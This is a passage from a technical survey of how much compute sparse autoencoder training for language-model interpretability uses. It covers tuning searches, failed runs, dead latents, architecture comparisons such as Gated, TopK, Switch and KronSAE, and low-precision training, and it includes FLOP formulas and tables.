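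Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledge that the best balance between latents and steps may change at compute budgets above those they tested. Anthropic's April 2024 update adds that such trends probably vary with the model, the layer and the details of optimisation, and that tuning the learning rate together with the other settings might change them. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out a similar limit in OpenAI's law for predicting error from width and sparsity, which Gao and colleagues fitted at a single layer without examining whether it differs between layers.

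Changes to the method can also make old settings obsolete. Anthropic's default learning rate rose from 5×10⁻⁵ in April 2024 to 2×10⁻⁴ in January 2025, when it recommended much larger batches and a JumpReLU activation. Llama Scope's rate is 8×10⁻⁴, four times the later Anthropic value. This 16-fold range across different setups shows that copying a rate from another paper is risky, though it doesn't measure how far a group's rate could be from the best one.

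Gao and colleagues saw little effect from changing Adam's settings or the weight of the auxiliary loss, which suggests leaving them out of a search. L0 can be more sensitive to training choices than reconstruction error is. In some of Anthropic's tests, halving the number of latents and doubling the training length, which kept compute the same, changed the reconstruction error by no more than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. A search based only on the loss would treat those two SAEs as nearly equal.

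Two runs with the same settings can produce different latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained TopK transcoders on a layer of Gemma 3 4B with different random seeds. Roughly 30% of latents had a close match in a run with another seed at a width of about 32,000, but only about 2% did at a width of a million. The latents of one small run are therefore a weak guide to what a wide run will learn, and a group that chooses settings by inspecting latents may need several seeds for each candidate.

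### Projects that report more of their search

A few recent papers give enough detail to show how large a tuning search can be, although none of them accompanies a suite on the scale of Gemma Scope. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* comes closest to a complete figure, reporting about 20 GPU-days on H100s, or 480 GPU-hours, "including preliminary experiments". It doesn't separate the preliminary experiments from the rest, so the total can help in planning a similar project but doesn't show what share went to tuning.

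*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) lists H100-hours for its reported experiments and estimates that the whole project, including exploratory runs and sweeps, used roughly two to three times that amount. The unreported work therefore added roughly 100% to 200% to the reported compute, more than the 56% ladder but less than a search with five full-sized runs. The ratio covers the evaluation of SAEs, which was a large part of the project, so it may not apply to a group that mainly trains them.

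Shabalin and Piotrowski report 1,000 to 1,200 hours on H200 GPUs and state that this excludes exploratory runs. They searched for learning rates by hand. If exploratory runs took the same share of compute as in the benchmark study, the full total would be between 2,000 and 3,600 hours, but they don't report that total.

Publishing the grid itself is also useful. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the values tried on the small model Pythia 70M: six for TopK, five for an ordinary ReLU SAE, and 12 combinations for a variant with two penalty coefficients. A reader who knows the width and the number of tokens can multiply these counts by $12ndT$ to get the compute for the whole grid.

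The machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks for more information about compute than most papers provide. In its checklist, it asks authors to estimate their total compute and to disclose whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example in preliminary or failed runs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) answers "Yes" to the compute question and gives the GPU type and about 12 hours per model, but its answer doesn't include a total or mention preliminary runs.

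The most detailed log comes from outside SAE research. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports its training time by experiment, beginning with a grid of 2,160 runs that took an estimated 260 to 415 GPU-hours, or about 7 to 12 minutes per run. The log excludes idle time and failed attempts. Run durations alone are not enough to calculate GPU time, because runs can share a GPU. Ten of the paper's later runs lasted 105 hours in total, but they ran side by side within about 11 hours. If they shared one GPU, as the paper assumes, adding up their durations would overstate the GPU time more than ninefold.

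## Failed runs, abandoned configurations and dead latents

SAE papers mostly mention a failed run when the fix for it became part of the training method, and they rarely report how many runs failed before the fix. With dead latents, the compute total does include the run that produced them, but part of the resulting dictionary is useless.

### Runs that diverged, crashed or stopped early

When Gao and colleagues scaled up their SAEs for GPT-4, training became unstable at higher learning rates and could diverge. They solved this with gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradients. Their SAEs for GPT-2 trained without clipping, so the problem may not have been predictable from the smaller runs.

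Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss, which revives dead latents, very occasionally produced a NaN ("not a number") in their largest runs. If a NaN reaches the weights, every later output is invalid, and the run is lost unless the team has saved an earlier copy of the weights. They set the auxiliary loss to zero whenever it was NaN, "to prevent training run collapse". They probably lost at least one run before adding this safeguard, but they don't say so.

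OpenAI stopped training its 16-million-latent SAE early for lack of compute. The run was a partial loss because Gao and colleagues had to leave the SAE out of their series of fully trained SAEs, where it would have been the widest.

He, Shu and colleagues report trouble replicating the original TopK SAE, which resets every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step. For Llama Scope, they let the lengths vary and took them into account when choosing the $k$ largest latents. To test this change, they also trained the original version, which explained at least 5 percentage points less of the variance in the activations than the modified one. They suspect a bug in their baseline implementation and leave the matter for future work.

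Repeating that baseline at the narrower Llama Scope width would take about 0.16% of the whole suite's compute if it used as many tokens as the other SAEs. The wasted compute is therefore tiny, but without a working baseline nobody can tell from this test whether the change improved the SAEs.

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues mention crashes and preemptions (when a computing cluster takes chips from one job to give to another). A job that resumes from a saved copy loses only the steps since the last save. If DeepMind saved a 24-hour run every hour, for example, an interruption would waste half an hour on average, or about 2% of the run. A run that diverges can waste much more, because the team may have to start again with different settings.

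### Methods that Anthropic recommended and dropped

Anthropic's monthly research notes are the best source on abandoned configurations, because the team published methods while still testing them. Its 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* resampled dead latents, periodically resetting their weights so that they could represent inputs the SAE reconstructed badly.

In January 2024, Anthropic recommended a replacement called ghost grads. It runs the SAE a second time using only the latents that have been inactive for 2 million tokens. This second pass uses an exponential function instead of the ReLU so that these latents still receive a gradient, and an extra loss trains them to reconstruct what the main pass missed. The resulting SAEs had very few dead latents, and often none.

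Ghost grads roughly doubled the training compute. Anthropic argued that this was often worthwhile, because more than half the latents in a very wide SAE could die even with resampling. If no latents die under ghost grads, doubling the compute reduces the compute per live latent when more than 50% would die under resampling. DeepMind later found that ghost grads lengthened its training by about 25% or less, which would lower that threshold to about 20% or less.

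By February, Anthropic was less confident in ghost grads. It had found a bug that marked every latent as dead at the start of training, and removing the bug made the results worse. Ghost grads greatly improved SAEs for one-layer models but made little difference in the first tests on larger ones.

In March, Anthropic reported that several earlier recommendations no longer gave a meaningful improvement after bug fixes and other changes to its training. In notes added to the January and February updates, the team said it had changed its mind about ghost grads, pruning and the Adam optimiser's beta1 setting.

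In April, Anthropic introduced a new recipe that used neither resampling nor ghost grads, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training and neither method lowered the loss. Anthropic considered the most important change to be a sparsity penalty that accounts for the length of each decoder direction. The team had trained SAEs with several million latents this way "without issues". A month later, however, 35% of the latents were dead in its 4-million-latent SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet.

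Google DeepMind also spent compute testing ghost grads. Its *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, published soon after Anthropic's March update, described tests on models from one layer up to 2.8 billion parameters. The original version usually did worse than resampling. The team traced this to a lone dead latent in a wide SAE receiving a far larger update than it would have if many others were dead. Scaling the extra loss by the share of dead latents made ghost grads competitive, but DeepMind saw no compelling reason to switch from resampling.

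This scaling also removed the benefit of treating every latent as dead at the start. This suggests that Anthropic's bug had helped because treating more latents as dead makes the update to each one smaller.

Some of Google DeepMind's ghost-grads runs diverged "catastrophically". A latent that the software had wrongly marked as dead occasionally activated strongly, and the exponential function turned that activation into a huge number. DeepMind capped the function at one and had no more failures of this kind, but the update doesn't give the number of runs lost.

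One group may use a method that another has abandoned. DeepMind adopted Anthropic's suggestion to set beta1 to zero and used that setting for the released Gemma Scope SAEs, although Anthropic had stopped seeing any benefit from it. OpenAI's auxiliary loss is similar to ghost grads.

Anthropic also returned to a method it had dropped, a sparsity penalty based on the tanh function. This penalty levels off for strong activations, so it doesn't shrink them as the usual penalty does. In Anthropic's February 2024 tests, the SAEs reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity, but many latents were active too often and were hard to interpret. The team varied both of the penalty's settings over a wide range and tried several changes to the architecture before setting the penalty aside. In January 2025, Anthropic included a tanh penalty in its recommended recipe, combined with a JumpReLU activation.

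A compute account of the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, published in May 2024, would list the tanh runs as an abandoned configuration, if it counted them at all, but an account of later SAEs would treat them as early development of the final method. Any total for search compute therefore needs a start date and a rule for dividing shared research between releases.

### Compute per live latent

By January 2025 Anthropic's recipe also had two new measures against dead latents: a small penalty on latents that don't activate, and starting offsets that make about 10,000 latents active on each input. Templeton and colleagues had earlier reported that about 65% of the 33,554,432 latents in Anthropic's widest SAE were dead at the end of training, leaving about 12 million alive. In OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead.

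Compute per live latent is the training compute divided by the number of latents still alive at the end. With $p$ as the dead share, the dense count gives

$$\frac{12\,n\,d\,T}{n(1-p)} = \frac{12\,d\,T}{1-p}$$

The width $n$ cancels out, so a wider SAE uses more compute per live latent only if it trains on more tokens or has a larger share of dead latents. The table leaves $d$ and $T$ as symbols where the groups haven't published their values.

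| SAE | Dead share | Live latents | Latents trained per live latent | FLOP per live latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 1,048,576 latents | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.02 | $12.2\,dT$ |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 4,194,304 latents | 35% | 2.7 million | 1.54 | $18.5\,dT$ |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 33,554,432 latents | 65% | 11.7 million | 2.86 | $34.3\,dT$ |
| GPT-4, 16 million latents | 7% | 15.6 million | 1.08 | $12.9\,dT = 5.2\times10^{11}\,d$ |

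If GPT-4's activation vectors have 12,288 numbers, as GPT-3's do, OpenAI used about 6.3×10¹⁵ FLOP per live latent. If the activation vectors for Anthropic's widest SAE have 8,192 numbers, Anthropic used 2.8×10¹⁴ FLOP per live latent for every billion training tokens, but the total can't be calculated without the token count.

Anthropic's widest SAE has eight times as many latents as its middle one but only 4.3 times as many live ones, so each additional live latent required 3.3 additional latents on average. An SAE with 12.6 million latents and OpenAI's share of dead latents would have as many live latents as Anthropic's widest, and training it would take 38% of the compute at the same $d$ and $T$.

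Anthropic may have used less compute per live latent than OpenAI. Assuming the two models' activation vectors have the same length, this is true if Anthropic trained its widest SAE on fewer than about 15 billion tokens, compared with the 40 billion OpenAI used for its own.

A low figure can also mean that the SAE stopped training too early. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later OpenAI paper, uses an SAE for GPT-4o with 2.1 million latents, trained on 136 billion tokens. Even if none of its latents are dead, its training took 1.6×10¹² FLOP per live latent for each dimension of the activation vector, about three times the figure for the GPT-4 SAE. The extra training may well have improved the latents, but compute per live latent doesn't measure that improvement.

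The gap between 65% and 7% isn't good evidence that TopK SAEs keep more latents alive than ReLU SAEs. Gao and colleagues found that their own ReLU baselines had about as few dead latents as their TopK SAEs, or fewer. They attribute the low rate in their TopK SAEs mainly to an auxiliary loss and to initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents died in a test with 2 million latents on GPT-2, which means that up to ten latents were trained for each one that stayed alive. Anthropic initialized its encoders the same way but didn't use an auxiliary loss, which may explain part of the gap.

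Shares of dead latents are comparable only if groups check for activity over the same number of tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic both used 10 million. He, Shu and colleagues aimed for about 10% inactive latents in Llama Scope, but checked only 100,000 tokens. In Anthropic's widest SAE, fewer than 300 latents are active on an average token, so a live latent activates on average fewer than 2.6 times per 100,000 tokens. Many of the rarer ones would not activate at all in a sample of that size and would be counted as dead.

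*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data, found that in SAEs with very few active latents, some latents that its test counted as dead activated occasionally. The paper suggests that training had settled on a poor solution, so these latents may still be of little use.

A count at the end of training also misses latents that were inactive only for a time. In the Llama Scope run that skipped the gradual reduction in active latents, none activated until about a third of the way through training, yet the final error was the same. A latent that is dead at the end may have been useful earlier, so the 65% dead share doesn't mean 65% of the compute was wasted.

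### Published training histories

A few smaller projects report more about individual runs. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) trained eight SAEs at each of two layers. For each checkpoint where any run had a dead latent, it lists the dead latents in every run. No run had more than 3 dead latents out of 16,384.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closest to a full failure log, but only for one site in SmolLM3-3B, a small open language model. Full-width SAEs reconstructed the activations at that site very badly. To find out why, the team examined the step-by-step histories of every run at the site, including pilot runs it had since replaced, and made 12 new runs of 450,000 steps each. It concluded that learning the activation thresholds had made training unstable, and that resetting the thresholds of revived latents prevented the collapse.

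According to the same appendix, the half-width run at this site was the only reported run that used that reset. This was not in the submitted paper, so readers could easily have blamed the collapse on width alone.

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) omits from one plot any run in which the share of live latents never reaches 90%. Preliminary experiments also included SAEs with the older sparsity penalty, but these were dropped because dead latents were harder to control.

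For the large releases, the share of runs that failed is unknown, but its possible effect on compute is easy to calculate. Suppose a share $q$ of attempts fails, each after a fraction $f$ of a full run, and the team repeats every failed run from the beginning until it succeeds. The failed runs then add

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,f$$

to the compute for the successful ones. If 5% of attempts fail halfway through, they add 2.6%, and if 20% do, they add 12.5%. Even a failure rate of one in five would fit within DeepMind's published total for Gemma Scope, provided the total included almost no tuning runs. For a project built around one very wide SAE, a single failure halfway through would add 50%, unless the team could resume from a saved copy.

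## What architecture comparisons count as compute

Papers that report that one SAE architecture needs less compute than another usually compare finished training runs, which leaves out most of the compute spent on search. Some give both architectures the same number of FLOP, some the same number of tokens or latents, and a few measure seconds per step. An architecture can do better on one of these measures and worse on another.

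### Gated SAEs and their wider baselines

In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues apply the sparsity penalty only to the part of the autoencoder that chooses the active latents, so the penalty no longer shrinks the activations. A yes-or-no choice provides no gradient, so they also train that part to reconstruct the input by itself. This requires a second decoder pass at every training step, which they estimate adds 50% to the compute.

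"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" gave the ordinary ReLU SAEs 50% larger dictionaries to compensate for the extra compute needed to train Gated SAEs. On Gemma 7B, for example, it compared a Gated SAE with 131,072 latents to a ReLU SAE with about 197,000. The Gated SAEs still reconstructed the activations better at the same L0, and at many sites they needed about half as many active latents for the same quality.

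The 50% figure is probably an upper limit. The usual $12nd$ covers six matrix products. The second decoder pass adds one more, and sending its gradient back to the latents adds another. The pass uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so there is no weight gradient to compute. If the software computes the shared encoder product only once, a Gated SAE takes $16nd$, a third more than a ReLU SAE of the same width. The wider baselines take $18nd$, so they performed worse despite using about 12% more training compute.

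This comparison excludes the compute used to generate activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that training time typically increases by much less than 50%, because much of it goes to generating activations or reading them from disk. For a 131,072-latent SAE on Gemma 2 9B, with a full forward pass run for that SAE alone, a 50% increase in SAE training FLOP would raise total FLOP by only 12%.

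The baselines could also have used 50% more compute by training on 50% more tokens at the same width instead of widening the dictionary. This might have helped them more or less than the extra latents did.

### The operation that stays dense

OpenAI's software lowers these counts by skipping inactive latents. It uses two kernels (low-level GPU routines). One multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one, and the other computes the product of two dense matrices only at the positions needed. Together they handle the decoder's forward pass and the gradients of the decoder, the latents and the encoder. With $k$ active latents, each of these four computations takes about $2kd$ FLOP per token instead of $2nd$.

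The encoder's forward pass stays dense because the software can't tell which latents are the $k$ largest until it has computed a value for all $n$ of them. Ignoring the offset, the total per token is

$$2nd + 4 \times 2kd = 2d\,(n + 4k)$$

For 131,072 latents with 32 active, the compute is 5.99 times less than $12nd$, close to the theoretical limit of six. Gao and colleagues report that the encoder's forward pass accounts for much of the compute in practice.

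The auxiliary loss against dead latents adds only about 10% to compute because it uses the same sparse kernels. It runs the decoder again on a few hundred dead latents but reuses the encoder's output, so it adds only sparse operations. In dense software, it would need another decoder pass, decoder gradient and latent gradient, which total $6nd$ and would add 50%.

Sparse kernels would remove nearly all of the extra compute that Gated SAEs need, because the second decoder pass also works on mostly inactive latents. Compute would be roughly $2nd$ for a Gated SAE and roughly $3nd$ for the 50% wider baseline. Rajamanoharan and colleagues matched the two for compute on dense software, but with sparse kernels the baseline would use about 50% more.

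Gao and colleagues compared TopK with other activation functions at the same number of latents or the same sparsity, not at the same compute. They trained their ReLU baselines for eight epochs of 6.4 billion tokens and their Gated baselines for six. TopK's lower error in those tests is therefore evidence that it reconstructs better at a given width. The sixfold saving comes from software that skips inactive latents. In principle, the software could do the same for a ReLU SAE, although the number of active latents would then vary from token to token.

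### Work that FLOP counts omit

Finding the largest activations takes almost no arithmetic but a lot of time. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest activations across a whole batch, so each training step searches hundreds of millions of numbers or more. Dziarmaga, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *Prof-K*, timed this search for SAEs on GPT-2 XL with 65,536 to 262,144 latents. With PyTorch's standard routine, it took 18.5% to 25.1% of each step's time.

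GPT-2 XL's activation vectors have 1,600 numbers, so the matrix products take 19,200 FLOP for every value in that search. The search takes only a few comparisons per value, but it is slow because the GPU reads the whole array from memory several times.

Prof-K estimates a cutoff from a small random sample, reads the array once, keeps everything above the cutoff, and runs an exact search on the values it kept. If the sample was misleading, it tries again, so the result is always exact. Training steps ran 1.20 to 1.30 times as fast, and the SAEs were virtually identical. For the widest SAEs at the largest batch size, a billion-token run fell from 8.97 to 6.91 GPU-hours with the same FLOP count.

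A comparison at equal FLOP therefore favours BatchTopK over JumpReLU, which needs no search. GPU-hours also depend on batch size. At 131,072 latents, increasing the batch from 4,096 to 12,288 tokens cut GPU-hours by 10% with the standard routine, for the same FLOP.

Merging several operations into one kernel can also save time. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* adds the error calculation to OpenAI's sparse decoder kernel, which shortens a TopK step from 10.48 to 9.92 milliseconds. The paper's multi-sparsity SAE, which also uses the merged kernel, takes 10.05 milliseconds. That is 4% faster than TopK with the original kernel but 1.3% slower than TopK with the merged one. These timings use batches of only 64 tokens, so the percentages may differ at normal batch sizes.

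### Switch SAEs

A Switch SAE reduces the encoder's dense product. Mudide and colleagues split the dictionary into $N$ smaller SAEs, called experts, and add a router, a small network that assigns each expert a probability for the current activation vector. Only the most probable expert runs. Its output is multiplied by its probability so that gradients reach the router, and an extra loss penalizes uneven use of the experts.

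They tested the design mainly on layer 8 of GPT-2, with about 820 million training tokens, and compared it with other SAEs in two ways:

- In the FLOP-matched tests, each expert had 24,576 latents, as many as the whole TopK SAE. With eight experts the Switch SAE had 196,608 latents but used about the same compute per token. It reconstructed better than TopK, Gated and ReLU SAEs.
- In the width-matched tests, 16 to 128 experts shared 24,576 latents. The error was somewhat higher than for TopK but mostly lower than for ReLU and Gated SAEs, with far fewer FLOP.

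In a scaling study with 32 active latents, Switch SAEs often needed about a tenth of the training compute to reach the same error as TopK SAEs. A Switch SAE with eight experts that is FLOP-matched to a TopK SAE has eight times as many parameters to store and update, and each expert trains on only about an eighth of the tokens.

Mudide and colleagues treat the router as negligible because it holds at most 0.3% of the parameters. That is a good approximation in the FLOP-matched tests. In the width-matched tests with many experts it is not, because the router runs in full for every token while only one expert does. The exact formula in their appendix gives

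$$6d\left(N + \frac{2n}{N}\right)$$

With 128 experts and 24,576 latents, the router has a third as many parameters as the one active expert. Counting the router lowers the headline reduction in FLOP per token from up to 128 times to 96 times. With OpenAI's kernels and 64 active latents, the reduction would be about 30 times, because the active expert has only 192 latents and skipping the inactive ones saves much less.

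The formula also leaves out activation generation. Running GPT-2 up to layer 8 takes about half as many FLOP as training the dense TopK SAE. If activations were generated separately for each SAE, the total for the 128-expert version, including activation generation, would be about a third of the TopK total. The formula doesn't count the 22 runs used to set the weight of the load-balancing loss either.

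The experts in a Switch SAE learn some of the same features. Mudide and colleagues count a latent as a duplicate if its cosine similarity with another latent is above 0.9. They found practically no duplicates in TopK SAEs, but 5% to 10% in Switch SAEs. A 10% duplicate rate raises the compute per distinct latent by only 11%, which is small compared with the compute saved. Switch SAEs also have more latents that are similar but not duplicates, and this redundancy is harder to express as compute.

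The savings also depend on the site. On the residual stream of GPT-2's second layer, replacing TopK with an eight-expert Switch SAE of the same width lowered the recovered share of the language model's loss from 0.997 to 0.996. On the MLP output of the same layer, the same replacement lowered it from 0.888 to 0.701. In a suite like Gemma Scope, which has SAEs at three sites per layer, the residual-stream result may not hold at the other two.

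*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) reduces the overlap by activating at least two experts per token and adding a method called feature scaling. At an L0 of 16, feature scaling more than halved the share of near-duplicates. But running two experts takes twice the compute of running one of the same size, so routing saves less.

### Smaller encoders

KronSAE is another way to shrink the dense product (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025, *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*). It divides the encoder into heads. Each head computes $p$ values of one kind and $q$ of another, and every pair with one value of each kind forms a latent that can be active only if both values are. A head supplies $pq$ latents but needs only $p + q$ rows in the encoder matrix. With $p = q = 4$, 8 rows give 16 latents, so the encoder is half its usual size.

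In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, this architecture cut encoder FLOPs by more than 40% and lowered explained variance by less than 1%, with both kinds of SAE trained on the same number of tokens. It came closest to matching TopK at $p = 1$, but that setting saves no compute because the encoder needs $q + 1$ rows for $q$ latents.

Depending on the software, the change can save less than 40% of the FLOP in a whole training step. Kurochkin and colleagues count only the forward pass and assume a sparse decoder, so nearly all the FLOP they count are in the encoder. In dense software, the encoder accounts for at most half of the $12nd$ FLOP, and the same change saves about 20%. The table shows the same effect for the other designs. It gives approximate FLOP per token for SAEs with $n$ total latents, leaving out routing and other small terms.

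| Architecture | Dense software | Software that skips inactive latents |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or TopK | $12nd$ | $2nd$ |
| TopK with auxiliary loss | $18nd$ | $2.2nd$ |
| Gated | $16nd$ | $2nd$ |
| ReLU with a 50% wider dictionary | $18nd$ | $3nd$ |
| Switch with 8 experts | $1.5nd$ | $0.25nd$ |
| KronSAE with a half-size encoder | $9nd$ | $nd$ |

The Switch SAE keeps its eightfold advantage over plain TopK in both columns, so that comparison is fairly robust to the choice of software. Gated SAEs and KronSAE look much better in the right-hand column. The same problem arises in research on sparse language models, where *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) counts FLOP both on non-zero weights only and on an equivalent dense model, and finds that its conclusions depend on which count it uses.

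Kurochkin and colleagues also timed complete training steps and found that step time grew more slowly with $d$ for KronSAE than for TopK. Unusually, they also report their total compute, which was about 330 H100 GPU-days for all experiments, including preliminary research.

A smaller SAE doesn't always take less compute to train. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same weights for the encoder and decoder and fixes most of them at zero. This reduces the number of stored parameters, but FLOPs fall only if the software also skips the zeros. The paper's main test used 4,096 latents and 200,000 training tokens on Pythia-70M, which is far too small to show how the design behaves at the scale of the published suites.

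### One SAE for several layers or sizes

Group-SAE trains fewer SAEs, leaving the cost of each one unchanged. To form the groups, Ghilardi and colleagues measure the angles between activation vectors from different layers and merge the most similar layers. Counting the shared activation pass, their totals are:

| Language model | Layers | Groups | One SAE per layer (FLOP) | One SAE per group (FLOP) | Saving |
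|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 6 | 1.34×10¹⁸ | 0.77×10¹⁸ | 42.5% |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 9 | 4.73×10¹⁸ | 2.21×10¹⁸ | 53.3% |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 6 | 12.48×10¹⁸ | 5.77×10¹⁸ | 53.7% |

The team doesn't count the compute used to choose the groups, but this barely affects the total. The angles used to compare layers come from activations on 10 million tokens, 1% of the training text, and training needs those activations anyway. Comparing every pair of layers in Pythia 1B takes about 5×10¹² FLOP, roughly a millionth of the total. Finding the limit on how different the layers in a group may be took substantial compute, however, because the team trained SAEs for every possible number of groups.

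The grouped SAEs reconstruct slightly worse than one SAE per layer, leaving about 1.5 percentage points more of the variance unexplained. Ghilardi and colleagues also trained a smaller SAE on every layer, using the same total FLOP as the grouped SAEs. On Pythia 1B, inserting the smaller SAEs' reconstructions raised the language model's loss by 8.1%, compared with 6.4% for the grouped ones. Groups of equal size, chosen without measuring angles, raised it by 6.6%, and on Pythia 160M they did better than the groups chosen by angle. Most of the benefit on this measure seems to come from sharing SAEs between layers rather than from using angles to choose the groups.

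The comparison also lacks a baseline that trains one SAE per layer on fewer tokens. Each SAE trains on a billion tokens whether it serves one layer or several, so most of the saving from grouping comes from training on fewer activation vectors overall. On Pythia 1B, training 16 full-width SAEs on about 460 million tokens each would take as much compute as the grouped version. If reconstruction is nearly as good after 460 million tokens as after a billion, shorter training could save as much as grouping.

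Matryoshka SAEs share compute between sizes instead of layers. The first part of the dictionary must work by itself as a small SAE, a longer part as a medium one, and so on. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained nested SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Training three separate SAEs would take 1.75 times the FLOP of training the largest alone. In theory, the nested version needs about as much compute as the largest alone, since all three sizes share one encoder pass. In practice, each step took about 1.25 times as long, so the actual saving is closer to 29% than the theoretical 43%.

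### Low precision and recomputation

The same architecture with the same FLOP count by formula can also take very different amounts of memory and time. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire of Goodfire, compared 72 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B, all with 32,768 latents and 500 million training tokens. The SAEs differed in the number of bits used for the weights, the matrix products and the optimiser state (the running averages that Adam keeps for every weight).

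The savings are larger for wider SAEs. With 262,144 latents on one H100, training in 32-bit precision used 49.6 gibibytes of memory and took 0.179 seconds per step. Training with 16-bit weights and 8-bit optimiser state used 22.5 gibibytes and took 0.127 seconds per step, a 29% reduction in chip time, compared with 17% to 23% for Prof-K.

With recomputation, the software discards the largest intermediate results and calculates them again when it needs them. At 524,288 latents, this halved memory use and made each step 1.39 times as long. The chip performs more operations, but the $12ndT$ formula gives the same total with or without recomputation.

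Together, the two methods make it possible to train an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on a single H100 that also holds Gemma 2 2B, at 0.78 seconds per step. At that speed, a billion tokens would take about 53 hours, and the 16 billion tokens that DeepMind used for its million-latent SAEs would take about 35 days. Goodfire's test ran for only 200 steps, which is enough to show that such an SAE can be trained on one GPU but not to measure its quality.

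In the first attempt, a bug made every precision setting reach the same maximum width. A few small 32-bit quantities caused the software to convert its largest array to 32 bits as well. Fixing this cut peak memory from 42.7 to 22.5 gibibytes. A comparison made before the fix would have wrongly suggested that low precision doesn't help to train wider SAEs.

Low precision also suits some architectures better than others. In SAEs with learned thresholds, such as JumpReLU SAEs, 8-bit optimiser state rounded away most of the threshold updates. With the same sparsity coefficient, the SAE had 17 active latents per token in full precision and 70 with 8-bit state. Keeping only the thresholds' optimiser state in 32 bits largely fixed this, though chanind-goodfire tested the fix with one seed and a shorter run. A group that compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU using the 8-bit recipe without this fix could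 easily mistake the rounding problem for a weakness of JumpReLU.

The table summarises what each comparison holds equal. None of the reported gains includes tuning runs.

| Method | Held equal | Reported gain | Other costs or differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | estimated training FLOP | about half the L0 at similar quality | activation generation |
| TopK | width or sparsity | lower error than ReLU | training length |
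| Prof-K | everything except the search | 1.20 to 1.30 times the speed | none for the SAE itself |
| Switch, FLOP-matched | FLOP per token, tokens | lower error | more parameters, activation generation |
| Switch, width-matched | width, tokens | up to 128 times fewer FLOP | router, activation generation |
| KronSAE | width, tokens | over 40% fewer encoder FLOP | backward pass, activation generation |
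| Group-SAE | width, tokens per SAE | 42.5% to 53.7% fewer FLOP | fewer tokens per layer |
| Matryoshka | largest width, tokens | three sizes in 1.25 times the step time | activation generation |
| Low precision | architecture, width, tokens | 1.41 times the speed | larger errors on rare inputs |

### Equal error, different latents

Most of these comparisons rank SAEs by reconstruction error, but people train SAEs for their latents. Gao and colleagues call it unfair to compare the error of SAEs with different widths, because a larger dictionary makes low error easier to reach. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct every input perfectly by giving each its own latent, but those latents would be uninformative. This objection strengthens the result for Gated SAEs, which beat wider baselines, but weakens the FLOP-matched result for Switch SAEs, which had up to eight times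 as many latents as the TopK SAE.

Some of the papers test the latents directly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people rate 342 latents as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, mostly without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. Gated SAEs scored 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The team warns that equally interpretable latents may not be equally useful, for example for steering a model or tracing how it reaches an answer.

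Mudide and colleagues asked a language model to predict from a written description whether a Switch SAE latent would activate. The model did about as well with FLOP-matched Switch SAEs as with TopK SAEs. With width-matched Switch SAEs, it was better at recognising text that activates a latent but worse at ruling out text that doesn't. The team suspects that these SAEs tend to contain duplicates of common latents, which are easy to detect and prone to false alarms.

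An SAE with lower reconstruction error can be less interpretable. Peter and Søgaard compared their Matryoshka SAEs with a less compute-intensive alternative, which trains one ordinary SAE and makes smaller versions by keeping only its most important latents. The Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed better, but the pruned SAEs were more interpretable. KronSAE's latents scored higher than TopK's in similar tests, although its reconstructions were often slightly worse. A ranking by compute at equal error would place both the pruned SAEs and KronSAE too low for someone who mainly wants interpretable latents.

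Standard tests of the latents can miss damage too. In Goodfire's study, storing the optimiser state in 8 bits lowered the average score on 113 classification tasks by less than changing the random seed did. But the reconstruction error was 23 times that of the full-precision SAEs on the first tokens of a text, which have unusually large activations in Gemma and were left out of the training data. Randomising the direction of rounding in the optimiser reduced this to about twice the full-precision error and added about 1.6% to the time per step.

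## How search costs can change which architecture is cheaper

A new SAE architecture can use less compute per run than the old one but more in total if finding settings that work for it takes a longer search.

### Correcting the saving for one SAE

Suppose a released run takes compute $C$ with the old architecture and $C/s$ with the new one, so the new one is $s$ times cheaper. Let the search cost be $m_{\text{old}}$ or $m_{\text{new}}$ times one released run of the same architecture. A group that wants a single SAE then spends $C(1+m_{\text{old}})$ with the old architecture and $(C/s)(1+m_{\text{new}})$ with the new one. Dividing the first total by the second gives the corrected saving:

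$$s\,\frac{1+m_{\text{old}}}{1+m_{\text{new}}}$$

The published saving is right only if both architectures need the same multiple, because the search then cancels out. For example, a new architecture might halve the compute per run but need a search worth eight runs, where the old one needs two. Counting the final run, the corrected saving is 2 × 3/9, or 0.67, so the new architecture takes one and a half times as much compute as the old one. With the two multiples swapped, it would take one-sixth as much compute instead of half.

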